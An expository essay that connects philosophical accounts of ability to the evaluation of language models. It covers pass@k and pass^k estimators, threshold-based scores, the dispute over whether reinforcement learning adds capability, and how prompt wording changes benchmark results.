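This is a good reply to Kenny. In the weak sense, the hopeless player can hit the bullseye and Kenny can draw a red card. That is usually too trivial to be worth saying, so people assume the strong sense is meant. But if the player were recovering from an injury and the question were which parts of the wall a dart could reach, "She can hit the bullseye" would be true and informative in the weak sense. In the strong sense, the argument about the cards fails, because there may be a case in which Kenny knowingly draws a red-or-black card but no case in which he knowingly draws a red one.

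Schwarz also objects to requiring success across many circumstances. Usain Bolt could run 100 metres in under 10 seconds, though not when he had just woken up, had just eaten or was on a plane. It was enough that he could do it under a few special conditions. Jaster could answer that only races in good conditions are relevant, but then whether someone has an ability depends mostly on which situations are counted. For models, the example supports requiring success on some prompt rather than on most prompts, though it doesn't show that one lucky sample is enough. A model that needs a particular wording is rather like a runner who needs a track and a warm-up.

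Santorio, in *Ability as Dependence Modality*, keeps "some case" as the core meaning and adds the condition that whether the agent succeeds must depend on the agent's own features, given the laws of nature and a suitable background. The condition is met if, with the features, laws and background held fixed, the agent succeeds in all the remaining cases or fails in all of them. If the outcomes are mixed, "She is able to hit the target" is neither true nor false, and neither is "She is not able to hit it." This explains why both sound wrong for a beginner. A true ability claim therefore requires success in every remaining case, although the core meaning alone requires success in only one.

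Santorio mainly argues against the idea that ability is about agents choosing actions. Steel is able to withstand great pressure, and an algorithm is able to approximate the solutions of an equation, although neither intends anything. Guaranteed success is not enough for ability either. If a magician is going to steer Ben's dart to the target whatever Ben does, Ben can't miss, but it still sounds wrong to say that he is able to hit it. A model that correctly answers "The answer is 124. What is 48 + 76?" is in much the same position, since its success does not depend on any skill at addition.

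### From agents to models

We can compare these theories using models A and B from the previous section, treating prompts as options and samples as outcomes. Model A had one prompt with a success rate of 0.95 and nine that never worked, while all ten of model B's prompts had a success rate of 0.10.

| Theory | Pattern | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some case, including Schwarz's weak sense | Some prompt, some sample | true | true |
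| Brown | Some prompt, every sample | false | false |
| Mandelkern and colleagues, for a single occasion | Some prompt, and the one sample that would result | unsettled | unsettled |
| Jaster | A high enough share of all samples from all prompts | false (0.095) | false (0.10) |
| Santorio | Some sample, provided all succeed or all fail | neither | neither |

None of these separates the two models. Replacing Brown's "every" with Jaster's proportion does separate them, because the result, "Some prompt succeeds on most samples," is true only of A. Jaster could reach the same verdict by counting only the good prompt as relevant, but that choice of situations reintroduces "some prompt."

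The comparison is imperfect because Brown's options belong to the agent, whereas the user, not the model, chooses the prompt. Harding and Sharadin treat what a model can do and what a user can do with it as separate questions and address only the first.

They begin with what they call the orthodox analysis, which they take to be the one machine-learning practitioners work with. On this analysis, a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds across items under some background conditions, such as a template and sampling settings. The pattern is "some conditions, most items", so a failure under one template doesn't refute the claim, because another might work. They compare such a model to a person who can tell Ming vases from forgeries but fails in bad light.

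They object that a model can succeed reliably by coincidence. Suppose a prompt instructs a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34. The output is correct, but the model hasn't added anything. Real cases are less obvious. BERT, an early language model, did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by relying on shortcuts such as how many words the sentences shared. Its accuracy dropped on examples that researchers built to defeat those shortcuts.

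Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition. There must be some background conditions in which the following holds reliably across items: if the model's output is best explained as an attempt at the task, the output succeeds. They call this "trying" for short, without claiming that models have intentions. One way to test for it is to change the input and see what happens to the output:

- A change that matters to the task should change the output. Replacing 23 with 24 should no longer produce 57.
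- A change that doesn't matter should leave the output as it was. Replacing "+" with "plus" should still produce 57.

The model that always outputs 57 fails the first test. If the prompt had asked for a random number between 50 and 60, a model that happened to output 57 would probably fail the second. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the tests have limits. In translation, for example, almost any change to the input matters to the task, so there may be no irrelevant change to use for the second test.

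Their full protocol has five steps:

1. Decide what counts as success and generate many items.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out steps 3 and 4 for each.
3. Turn each item into a prompt and obtain an output.
4. Use a test chosen in advance to check whether each output is an attempt at the task, and discard those that aren't.
5. If the model reliably succeeds on the remaining items under some set of conditions, it has the capability. If there is no such set, it lacks it.

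Step 4 makes the success rate a share of attempts instead of all items. A model that attempts 10 of 100 items and gets 9 right has succeeded on 90% of its attempts but only 9% of the items. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when so few attempts remain.

The condition does help explain the effects of prompts and training. Worked examples in a prompt may raise accuracy partly by making clear which task to attempt, whereas a request for step-by-step reasoning makes an attempt more likely to succeed. Training on human ratings of their outputs makes models refuse harmful requests more often. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training mostly reduces how often a model tries and leaves its underlying capability intact.

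But if such training worked perfectly, so that no prompt led to an attempt, it would be natural to conclude that the model had lost the capability. "If it tried, it would succeed" might still be true, as with Jaster's coma patient. Harding and Sharadin suggest borrowing the idea of an available action from Mandelkern and colleagues. They propose that an action is available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to produce it, which makes availability a matter of probability over samples.

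### UNIFORM

Harding and Sharadin give a reason to require reliability by imagining a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks each token uniformly at random from its vocabulary. UNIFORM could produce any text that a real language model could. If one success in some sample were enough for a capability, UNIFORM could add, translate, prove theorems and write malware. Harding and Sharadin hold that very few ability claims are true of it.

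Suppose UNIFORM's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and 124 is one of them. The chance that its first token is the right answer to 48 + 76 is then 1 in 50,000, and the chance of getting that answer at least once in 150,000 draws is about 95%. A particular ten-token answer would take around 10⁴⁷ draws on average, but its probability is still above zero. The prompt doesn't affect these probabilities, so with unlimited draws UNIFORM even satisfies "Every prompt succeeds on some sample". This is also a reason to be careful with pass@k at very large k. "Some sample" can't define a capability, because every model that gives every token a nonzero probability would then have every capability that consists in producing text. UNIFORM would almost never satisfy "at least one of ten samples", however.

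### Reliable over what?

UNIFORM fails because its samples are unreliable, but the definition that excludes it requires reliability across items. The protocol doesn't distinguish reliability across samples from reliability across items, because step 3 takes one output per item.

Suppose model C always gets 80 of 100 sums right and always gets the other 20 wrong, while model D has a success rate of 0.8 on every sum. With one output per sum, C scores 80 and D scores about 80. If "reliably" means at least 70%, C always passes and D passes in over 99% of tests. But sampling again under that template never corrects C's failures, while it usually corrects D's. Setting separate thresholds for items and samples distinguishes the models. Only C meets the standard "at least 70% of items succeed on at least 90% of samples", and only D meets the standard "at least 90% of items succeed on at least 70%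 of samples".

The random seed causes a further problem. Harding and Sharadin count it among the background conditions, and their definition requires only that the model succeed under *some* background conditions. Read literally, the definition lets a tester search for a lucky seed. If a model has a success rate of 0.1 on each of three sums and the draws are independent, about one seed in a thousand will produce three correct answers. A long list of items makes such a seed practically impossible to find, but the definition itself does not rule it out.

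Harding and Sharadin do consider an extraordinary run of luck for UNIFORM, but the tests for trying exclude UNIFORM. If the seed is fixed, UNIFORM gives the same output when 23 becomes 24, so it fails the first test. If the seed varies, its output almost always changes when "+" becomes "plus", so it fails the second. The tests don't exclude the model with a success rate of 0.1, which may be genuinely attempting every sum. The simplest remedy is to keep "some" for the template and the other settings but require success on most samples drawn with random seeds.

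The second test for trying needs a similar repair. It requires the output to stay the same after a harmless rewording, but a model that answers 124 in 64% of samples will often change its answer even without a rewording. A tester could compare the probabilities of the answers before and after the rewording, or use deterministic decoding for both prompts.

The distinction also affects Harding and Sharadin's lower threshold for harmful capabilities like producing hate speech, where a single "situation" may be enough. If a "situation" is a prompt, UNIFORM doesn't meet the threshold, because no prompt leads it to produce hate speech on most samples. It does meet the threshold if a "situation" is a single sample and the tester draws enough samples.

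## Counting successes over repeated samples

If a tester fixes one prompt for each item, only the samples vary, and each item has a single success rate p. The tester must still decide how many samples have to succeed. Researchers mostly report two scores, both averaged over items. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k samples succeeds, and *pass^k* (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k succeed.

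If the samples are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ and all k succeed with probability pᵏ. For a single item, therefore,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

| k | pass@k at p = 0.3 | pass@k at p = 0.8 | pass^k at p = 0.3 | pass^k at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.800 | 0.300 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.510 | 0.960 | 0.090 | 0.640 |
| 5 | 0.832 | 0.9997 | 0.002 | 0.328 |
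| 10 | 0.972 | over 0.9999 | 0.000006 | 0.107 |
| 20 | 0.999 | over 0.9999 | about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.012 |

At k = 1 the two scores are the same. By k = 10, pass@k is close to 1 for both items, although the model usually fails on one of them.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, trace pass@k to a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues, who counted a programming problem as solved if any of k generated programs passed its tests. Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, solved 28.8% of 164 short programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100 samples each. Chen and colleagues print three of the problems, on which Codex's success rates per sample were 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Even at 0.005, the chance of at least one success in 100 samples is 0.39.

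*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for customer service, where a company needs the same request to succeed every time. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If every task had a success rate of 0.61, pass^8 would have been only about 2% (0.61⁸), so the model must have succeeded almost every time on some tasks and far less often on others. Both pass@k and pass^k depend on how success rates vary between items, so neither can be calculated from the average alone.

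### Estimating the scores

Testers don't know p, so they draw n samples per item, count the successes c, and consider every way of picking k samples from the n. With ten samples and three successes there are 45 pairs. Of these, 21 contain no success and 3 contain two. The estimate of pass@2 is then 24/45, or 0.53, and the estimate of pass^2 is 3/45, or 0.07. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to pick k things from n, the general formulas are

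pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) and pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over items. Both are *unbiased*, meaning that they are right on average over many repetitions of the test.

Putting c/n in place of p in the original formulas gives a *plug-in* estimate, which is biased. Suppose p is 0.5 and the tester draws two samples. The probabilities of zero, one and two successes are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The corresponding plug-in estimates of pass^2 are 0, 0.25 and 1, which average 0.375, while the true value is 0.25. For pass@2 they are 0, 0.75 and 1, which average 0.625, while the true value is 0.75. In general, the plug-in estimate is too high on average for pass^k and too low for pass@k.

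Pass@k also depends on the sampling temperature, and the best temperature can change with k. For one small version of Codex, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because a more varied set of samples is more likely to include a correct one. If a developer tunes the temperature separately for each k, the two scores describe different success rates, and a reader can't infer one from the other.

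### As k grows

As k grows, pass@k rises towards the share of items with any chance of success, and pass^k falls towards the share that never fail. Under plain sampling, these limits are usually 100% and 0%, even for UNIFORM. Many experiments use *top-p* sampling, which discards the least likely tokens at each step. A success rate can then be exactly 0 or 1, and the limits can differ between models, but they also depend on the cut-off the tester chooses.

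The strength of the claim "some sample succeeds" therefore depends on k, the number of samples. If each sample succeeds with probability p, a model needs about 0.69/p samples for an even chance of at least one success. That is 7 samples when p is 0.1, about 700 when p is 0.001, and about 700,000 when p is one in a million.

Guessing can inflate pass@k when there are few possible answers. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) tested a model on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. With 8,192 samples per problem, the model reached a pass@k of 100%. Random guessing among the 30 values would reach 97% at k = 100.

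A user also needs some way to recognise the successful sample. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that knows the tests pick the best of k samples. They also tested selection without the oracle, using a version of Codex with extra training on short functions. The model solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample. With 100 samples, it solved 77.5% when they chose the sample using the tests, but only 44.5% when they chose the sample the model gave the highest average log-probability per token. A user who couldn't run the tests would miss most of the benefit of the extra samples.

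### Setting a threshold instead

Dragoi and colleagues propose *Cover@τ*, the share of items whose success rate is at least τ. The score makes the required reliability explicit, since τ sets the threshold for saying that "most samples succeed" on an item.

In the previous section, model C always solved 80 of 100 sums and never solved the rest, while model D had a success rate of 0.8 on each sum. As k grows, D's pass@k rises towards 100% and its pass^k falls towards zero, while C stays at 80% on both. C also scores 80% on both Cover@0.7 and Cover@0.9, while D scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

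Both pass@k and pass^k turn out to be averages of Cover@τ over different thresholds. To see why, note that an event with probability p is equivalent to a random number between 0 and 1 landing at or below p. Taking k samples is then like drawing k random thresholds. At least one sample succeeds if p reaches the lowest threshold, and all of them succeed if p reaches the highest. Averaged over items, the chance that p reaches a threshold τ is Cover@τ. So pass@k averages Cover@τ over where the lowest of k random thresholds might fall, and pass^k does the same for the highest:

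pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹ Cover@τ dτ

pass^k = ∫₀¹ kτᵏ⁻¹ Cover@τ dτ

Dragoi and colleagues prove the formula for pass@k by integrating the derivative of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Integrating the derivative of pᵏ in the same way gives the formula for pass^k. At k = 1 every threshold has equal weight, and both formulas give the average success rate. At k = 20 the lowest threshold averages 1/21, or about 0.05, and the highest averages 20/21, or about 0.95. Pass@20 therefore mostly measures whether the model succeeds in at least a few per cent of samples, and pass^20 mostly measures whether it almost never fails.

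A model with the higher Cover@τ at every threshold therefore scores at least as high on pass@k and pass^k for every k. If two models rank differently on two of these scores, each must have the higher Cover@τ at some thresholds. For example, on five types of maths problem that differed from the training problems, a model trained with the PPO algorithm had a higher Cover@τ than one trained with GSPO at τ = 0.2 (22.7% to 20.3%), but a lower one at τ = 0.8 (13.7% to 15.4%).

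### Between one success and all

*G-Pass@k*, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the probability that at least a share τ of k samples succeed. It covers the whole range between pass@k and pass^k. For k = 5:

| Successes required | p = 0.3 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| at least 1 (pass@5) | 0.832 | 0.9997 |
| at least 3 | 0.163 | 0.942 |
| at least 4 | 0.031 | 0.737 |
| all 5 (pass^5) | 0.002 | 0.328 |

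As k grows with τ fixed, an item with p above τ almost always qualifies and an item with p below τ almost never does, so G-Pass@k approaches Cover@τ.

Majority voting belongs in the same range. If more than half the samples must be correct, the score is the "at least 3" row in the table for five samples, and essentially Cover@0.5 for large k. Many systems instead take the most frequent answer, even if it falls short of half, so no single threshold applies. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a sum 30% of the time. If the other 70% is spread evenly over seven wrong answers, the right answer will usually win the vote. If one wrong answer takes 40%, the right answer will usually lose, and taking more samples makes that more likely. Unlike pass@k, voting doesn't need anyone who can recognise the right answer.

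### Rankings that depend on the score

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, built a benchmark called Thinkingbox from 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. They ran 18 models 20 times on each task and checked whether the company's databases ended up in the right state. The open-weight model Kimi-K3 had the highest pass@20, at 93.89%, but its pass^20 was 17.60%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.53%, and ranked ninth on pass@20. Part of the variation between runs comes from the simulated customer, whose wording changes from run to run.

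| Model | Average success rate | Tasks with no success | Tasks with 1 to 19 successes | Tasks with 20 successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 106 | 160 | 241 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 147 | 129 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 31 | 408 | 68 |

Kimi-K3 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra have almost the same average, but Astra resembles model C and Kimi-K3 resembles model D. On most tasks, Astra either always succeeds or always fails, whereas Kimi-K3 sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails on four out of five tasks.

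The published pass^20 figures aren't quite comparable because they seem to use different estimates. With 20 runs, the unbiased estimate is the share of tasks with 20 successes, which for Kimi-K3 is 68 out of 507, or 13.4%. Li and colleagues say they used the plug-in estimate because the unbiased one gives zero for any task with even one failure, which makes weak models hard to tell apart. The plug-in estimate gives a task with 19 successes a score of 0.95²⁰, or 0.36. But the figure for Claude Opus 5 is exactly 241 out of 507, so it looks like the unbiased estimate. Counting only tasks with 20 successes for both models keeps their order the same and widens the gap.

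In Rupawalla (2026), in *Bank-World*, the subject is banking work, and four models made eight attempts at each of 50 tasks. On the 25 tasks that involved a conversation with a simulated colleague, three different models came first on three scores:

| Model | Successful attempts | Tasks with at least one success | Tasks with eight successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 36.5% | 22 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 36.5% | 19 | 1 |
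| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.0% | 18 | 2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42.5% | 14 | 5 |

Sol overtakes Opus as soon as two successes in a row are required, with a pass^2 of 36.3% against 29.6%. Rupawalla found the differences in average performance statistically inconclusive with only these 25 tasks. The ranking also doesn't always change. On the other 25 tasks, which had no such conversation, Sol led on average performance and on eight successes, and tied with Grok on at least one success.

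Counting "at least one success" also assumes that failed attempts do no harm, which is reasonable for a program that fails its tests but not for a bank transfer. In one Bank-World task, the models charged a customer twice for the same fees in 27 of 32 attempts.

### Does reinforcement learning add capability?

Much of the interest in pass@k at large k comes from a dispute about training. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the model generates several answers to each training problem, and software checks them and adjusts the model to make the correct ones more probable. This usually raises pass@1, but researchers disagree about whether it also gives the model new capabilities or only makes its existing successes more frequent.

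Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after this training. The trained models did better with one sample, but the *base models*, which had not had this training, overtook them with tens or hundreds of samples. On the maths benchmark Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead at k = 128. On a set of competition problems, the base model also solved nearly every problem that its trained version solved. They concluded that the base model limits what the trained model can do.

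To check for lucky guesses, they read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to easy school problems that it rarely got right. In 24 of 25 problems, at least one sample contained correct reasoning. They found the same pattern in programming, where it is almost impossible to pass every test by guessing. They concede that random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, but reply that their base models needed only 128 or 1,024 samples.

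In later results, too, pass@1 often rises while pass@k falls at large k, though the fall can be small. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training a 14-billion-parameter model raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) reports that pass@1 on hard maths problems rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3%.

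Some of the published crossings may not be real. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, required statistical evidence that the trained model was ahead at some k and behind at a larger one. Of nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, only one met this standard, and only narrowly. None did after a correction for testing nine models. The limit on response length also affected whether a crossing appeared. At a limit of about 8,000 tokens, 30.6% of one base model's responses were cut off, compared with 12.2% after training, and these responses counted as wrong. On the same problems, there was no crossing at that limit, an unconvincing one at 16,000 tokens and a statistically supported one at 32,000.

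Yang then ran a cleaner test with 1,060 new problems and the longest limit. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model at between about 10 and 60 samples, but the results did not support a loss for two models with 7 billion. Another experiment trained one small base model in several ways. All four versions trained with reinforcement learning fell behind at around 200 samples and were still behind at 4,096. So the effect exists, but Yue and colleagues' claim that it appears consistently across models is too strong.

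### Gains and losses on different items

A small change in pass@256 can hide large changes on individual problems. In Yang's example, a base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 samples. After training, it solved one in 105 of 128 samples and the other in none. Of the problems that base models solved only once in 128 or 256 samples, most that the trained models could still solve became several times easier. The whole loss at large k came from 2% to 3% of the problems the base model had solved. On these problems, training had made the model settle on one wrong answer, and it usually failed to recover even when Yang supplied up to the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution.

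Zhou offers an explanation for such losses. Training typically draws about eight samples per problem. If the success rate is 0.01, all eight fail 92% of the time, and the model gets no signal that favours the correct solution. Training on easier problems changes the same parameters and makes outputs less varied, so the rare solution can disappear before training reinforces it. On problems with base success rates between roughly 0.002 and 0.1, pass@256 fell by 39 points. This damage is much more widespread than Yang found, possibly because the models and training differed. When Zhou kept the model close to its original behaviour on problems where all eight base-model samples failed, pass@1 rose to 29.0% and pass@256 to 73.0%, both higher than with ordinary training.

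*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a falling pass@256 doesn't show that a model has learned nothing new. A problem with a success rate of 1/8 already has a pass@256 of almost exactly 1, so further training on it can't help and may narrow the range of solutions. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 samples became solvable during training, but more problems stopped being solvable. Training only on problems with no success in eight samples raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

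Reinforcement learning may not be the root cause either. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) reports similar losses when models learned to imitate written solutions. In one experiment, a model had to follow a chain of variables from a starting point, with nothing to indicate which of two branches was right. Its pass@k at large k rose and then fell as training went on. When the solutions ran backwards from the target, so the model never had to guess, pass@k stayed nearly perfect. On maths problems, making the opening tokens more varied recovered part of the loss without retraining, so some of the problems the model seemed to have lost the ability to solve were out of reach only under the usual sampling settings.

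### Different readings of "new capability"

In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that reinforcement learning does add capabilities, and they define a capability by the model's success rate on each item. They count the model as unable to solve an item if its success rate is below about 0.023, and as able to solve it if the rate is at least 0.125, an average of at least one success in eight samples.

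Their main argument concerns problems with several steps. If each of five steps succeeds independently with probability 0.3, the whole solution succeeds with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.0024. If the probability for each step rises to 0.7, the probability for the whole solution rises to 0.168. A model can thus go from "can't" to "can" on the whole problem just by getting better at steps it could already do. To test this, Wang and colleagues trained models on single operations in invented algebraic systems, then gave them problems with two to five operations. The models' success rates on these problems closely tracked the product of their success rates on the separate steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

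The example also shows how the two sides can disagree about the same model. With a success rate of 0.0024, the chance of at least one success is 0.27 in 128 samples and 0.92 in 1,024. The base model can't solve the problem by Wang and colleagues' definition, but it very probably can by Yue and colleagues' test at 1,024 samples, in which case training has only made success about 70 times more frequent.

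The disputed claims also differ in how they count items:

| Source | Claim, spelled out |
|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | After training, the share of items with at least one success in k samples is no higher, for large k. |
| Chen, Zheng and colleagues | Some items with no success in 256 samples before training have at least one afterwards. |
| Wang and colleagues | Some items go from a success rate below 0.023 to one of at least 0.125. |

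All three claims can be true of the same model. The share in the first row can fall even if the model solves some new items, as long as it loses more items than it gains. An item can cross Wang and colleagues' threshold without changing that share if the base model already solved it at least once in 1,024 samples.

A factual disagreement remains. Yue and colleagues also claim that the base model could already solve almost every problem the trained model solves, and Chen and Zheng's newly solvable problems seem to contradict this. But a problem with a base success rate of 0.002 has a 60% chance of producing no success in 256 samples, so the base model may already have been able to solve some of those problems, but only rarely. Settling this would require drawing far more samples from the base model on the problems that seem new. The experiments so far also used open models with at most 32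 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics, and training much larger models for much longer could give different results.

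## Averages, best cases and worst cases over prompts

With deterministic decoding, a prompt either succeeds or fails, so only a change of wording can change the result for an item. Suppose a tester puts five sums into three templates:

| | Sum 1 | Sum 2 | Sum 3 | Sum 4 | Sum 5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template 1 | right | right | right | right | wrong | 80% |
| Template 2 | right | right | wrong | wrong | right | 60% |
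| Template 3 | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | 40% |

At least six scores can summarize this grid, and each supports a different claim:

| Score | Value here | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Any-paraphrase accuracy | 100% | This share of the items each have some wording that works. |
| Best-template score | 80% | Some template works on this share of the items. |
| Average over prompts | 60% | A random template works on a random item with this probability. |
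| Median over templates | 60% | At least half of the templates work on at least this share of the items. |
| Worst-template score | 40% | Every template works on at least this share of the items. |
| All-paraphrase accuracy | 20% | On this share of the items, every wording works. |

The median is an example of a *quantile*. With 100 templates, the 5% quantile is the fifth-lowest accuracy, so 96 templates do at least that well. High accuracy at a low quantile is therefore good evidence for "Most templates work on most items."

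An average is less informative about whether most templates work. A model could average 60% because every template scores 60%, or because three templates in five are perfect and the others never work. The average does limit how many templates can work well, though. If it is 17%, at most 34% of the templates can have an accuracy of 50% or more, since 34% of the templates at 50% accuracy would already bring the average to 17%. The rule for grids given earlier also implies that if the average is at least 75%, at least half of the templates work on at least half of the items.

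### Two meanings of "best prompt"

"The best prompt" can mean the one template that does best over all items, or the best wording for each item separately. In the grid above, these give 80% and 100%. The second figure is never lower, because any item that the best template gets right has at least one wording that works. With Y(i, j) equal to 1 if template i works on item j and 0 otherwise, and J items in total,

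maxᵢ (1/J) Σⱼ Y(i, j) ≤ (1/J) Σⱼ maxᵢ Y(i, j).

"The worst prompt" is ambiguous in the same way, but the inequality is reversed. The worst template scores 40% in the grid, while taking the worst wording for each sum gives 20%.

Researchers use the same words for both quantities. In *State of What Art?*, by Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), "maximum performance" is the performance of the best single template. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, by Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), "best performance" uses the best wording of each request, so it will tend to be higher even for the same model. Cao and colleagues had no templates to compare because they paraphrased each request as a whole, so the third paraphrase of one request has no particular connection with the third paraphrase of another.

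### Scores for templates

Interest in these scores grew after Sclar and colleagues showed in 2023 how much formatting can matter. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that subtle changes to templates moved the accuracy of some open models by up to 76 points. Sclar and colleagues proposed reporting the *performance spread*, the best template's score minus the worst template's.

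Mizrahi and colleagues then tested 20 models across 39 tasks, most of them with well over a hundred templates. In one task, the model had to say which of two words rhymes with a third. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 8% when a comma came before the two options and 85% when a colon did. The ranking of the models also depended on the template. On 15 of 25 tasks, there were two templates under which more pairs of models came out in opposite orders than in the same order.

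Mizrahi and colleagues concluded that the score should depend on the purpose. They recommend the best-template score for a developer who will put every user's input into one fixed template, and the average for a company presenting a new model. The two scores can differ greatly. On the same rhyming task, the open model Falcon-Instruct-7B tied for first place with a best-template score of 0.74, but its average was 0.17. So at least one template worked on most items, but most templates did not.

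For products that handle many kinds of task, they suggest a combined score:

maximum × (1 − (maximum − average)).

Falcon's combined score would be 0.74 × 0.43, or about 0.32. A model that scored 0.32 with every template would get the same score, although no template would make it succeed on most items. The combined score may be useful for choosing between products, but it doesn't correspond to any one reading of "can".

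Running every item through a hundred templates is expensive. Polo and colleagues' method, PromptEval, runs only a small share of the combinations and estimates the rest. In its simplest form, it gives each template i a quality θᵢ and each item j a difficulty βⱼ, and assumes that

P(template i works on item j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ))).

On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, this gave good estimates of the quantiles over 100 templates with about as much computation as running two to four templates in full. Polo and colleagues suggest reading the median as typical performance, the 95% quantile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5% quantile as what an inexperienced user might get.

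The formula implies that a better template is more likely to work on every item, so the best template overall is also the best for each item. This simplification is reasonable for estimating the accuracy of templates, but it makes the method unsuitable for finding the best wording of each item. The paper's results show that the best template varies. The gap between the best and worst templates was fairly small over all of MMLU, but typically around ten points within a single subject. Some of the larger gap within subjects is probably due to chance, since each subject has far fewer questions. But a developer who chose a template for each subject might still do better than one who used a single template throughout.

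### The worst wording of each request

Cao and colleagues studied how badly a model could do if a user happened to choose an unlucky phrasing. They took requests from an existing benchmark, had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each, and corrected these by hand. GPT-4 Turbo then judged how likely each answer was to beat GPT-4 Turbo's own answer to the same request. The scores are therefore win rates rather than accuracies, and a score of 50 means the two answers were judged equally good.

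Llama-2-70B-chat scored 32 on the original wordings and 29 on average over all eleven. To see how the number of wordings mattered, Cao and colleagues also calculated its best and worst scores for smaller sets:

| Wordings per request | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.2 | 29.2 |
| 2 | 21.0 | 37.3 |
| 5 | 14.0 | 47.6 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 54.1 |
| 11 | 9.4 | 54.9 |

Each extra wording changes the scores less than the one before, and Cao and colleagues say that the scores level off. But doubling the number of wordings still lowered the worst score by 4.2 points from four to eight wordings, and by 4.0 from five to ten. If that continued, twenty wordings would lower it to about 6. A worst-case or best-case score means little without the number of wordings, just as pass@k means little without k.

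A user could hardly have avoided the bad wordings. The three Llama 2 models shared the same worst wording for only 2% of requests. When Llama-2-70B-chat had to choose between its own best and worst wordings, it picked the better one 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Cao and colleagues also averaged the model's token probabilities over all eleven wordings and generated a single answer from the result. This method scored 31, far above the worst wordings and far below the best. The score of 55 depends on using the best wording for each request. Like the one button in a hundred that hides Lizzie's prize, that wording exists, but neither the user nor the model can reliably identify it.

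### Stable averages and unstable answers

Results on questions with definite answers are clearer than win rates. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, used deterministic decoding to test 13 models on two benchmarks of factual questions (SimpleQA and TruthfulQA) and two of maths problems (GSM8K and MATH-500). The models ranged from Qwen-3 with 0.6 billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, so none was close to the leading systems of late 2026.

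The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini to paraphrase each question and tried to keep its meaning fixed. They dropped any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original, then had GPT-4.1-mini check that the rest asked for the same thing. Another model checked that the original and the paraphrase each implied the other. People who reviewed about 1,250 pairs agreed with these checks in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

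Average accuracy usually changed by less than five points between the original wording and the full set, and never by more than 7.3. Individual questions were much less stable. For Qwen-3 0.6B on GSM8K, 47.6% of the sets contained conflicting results. The best and worst cases were also far apart:

| Model and benchmark | Original wording | Average | Any-paraphrase | All-paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
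| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | 37.4% | 49.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 73.7% | 85.7% | 58.5% |
| Qwen-3 4B, TruthfulQA | 35.7% | 38.6% | 63.0% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 94.0% | 89.7% | 96.5% | 70.0% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B, GSM8K | 62.7% | 58.3% | 87.1% | 22.2% |

Faghih and colleagues give two different sets of all-paraphrase figures for the maths benchmarks. For GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, the figures are 70.0% and 87.2%. The lower set fits the rest of their data better. They also report how often results conflicted among questions the model first got right and among those it first got wrong. These rates imply that 26.5% of GPT-4.1's paraphrase sets were mixed, which is exactly the gap between 96.5% and 70.0%. The same calculation for Qwen-3 0.6B gives 65%, even higher than the published 47.6%.

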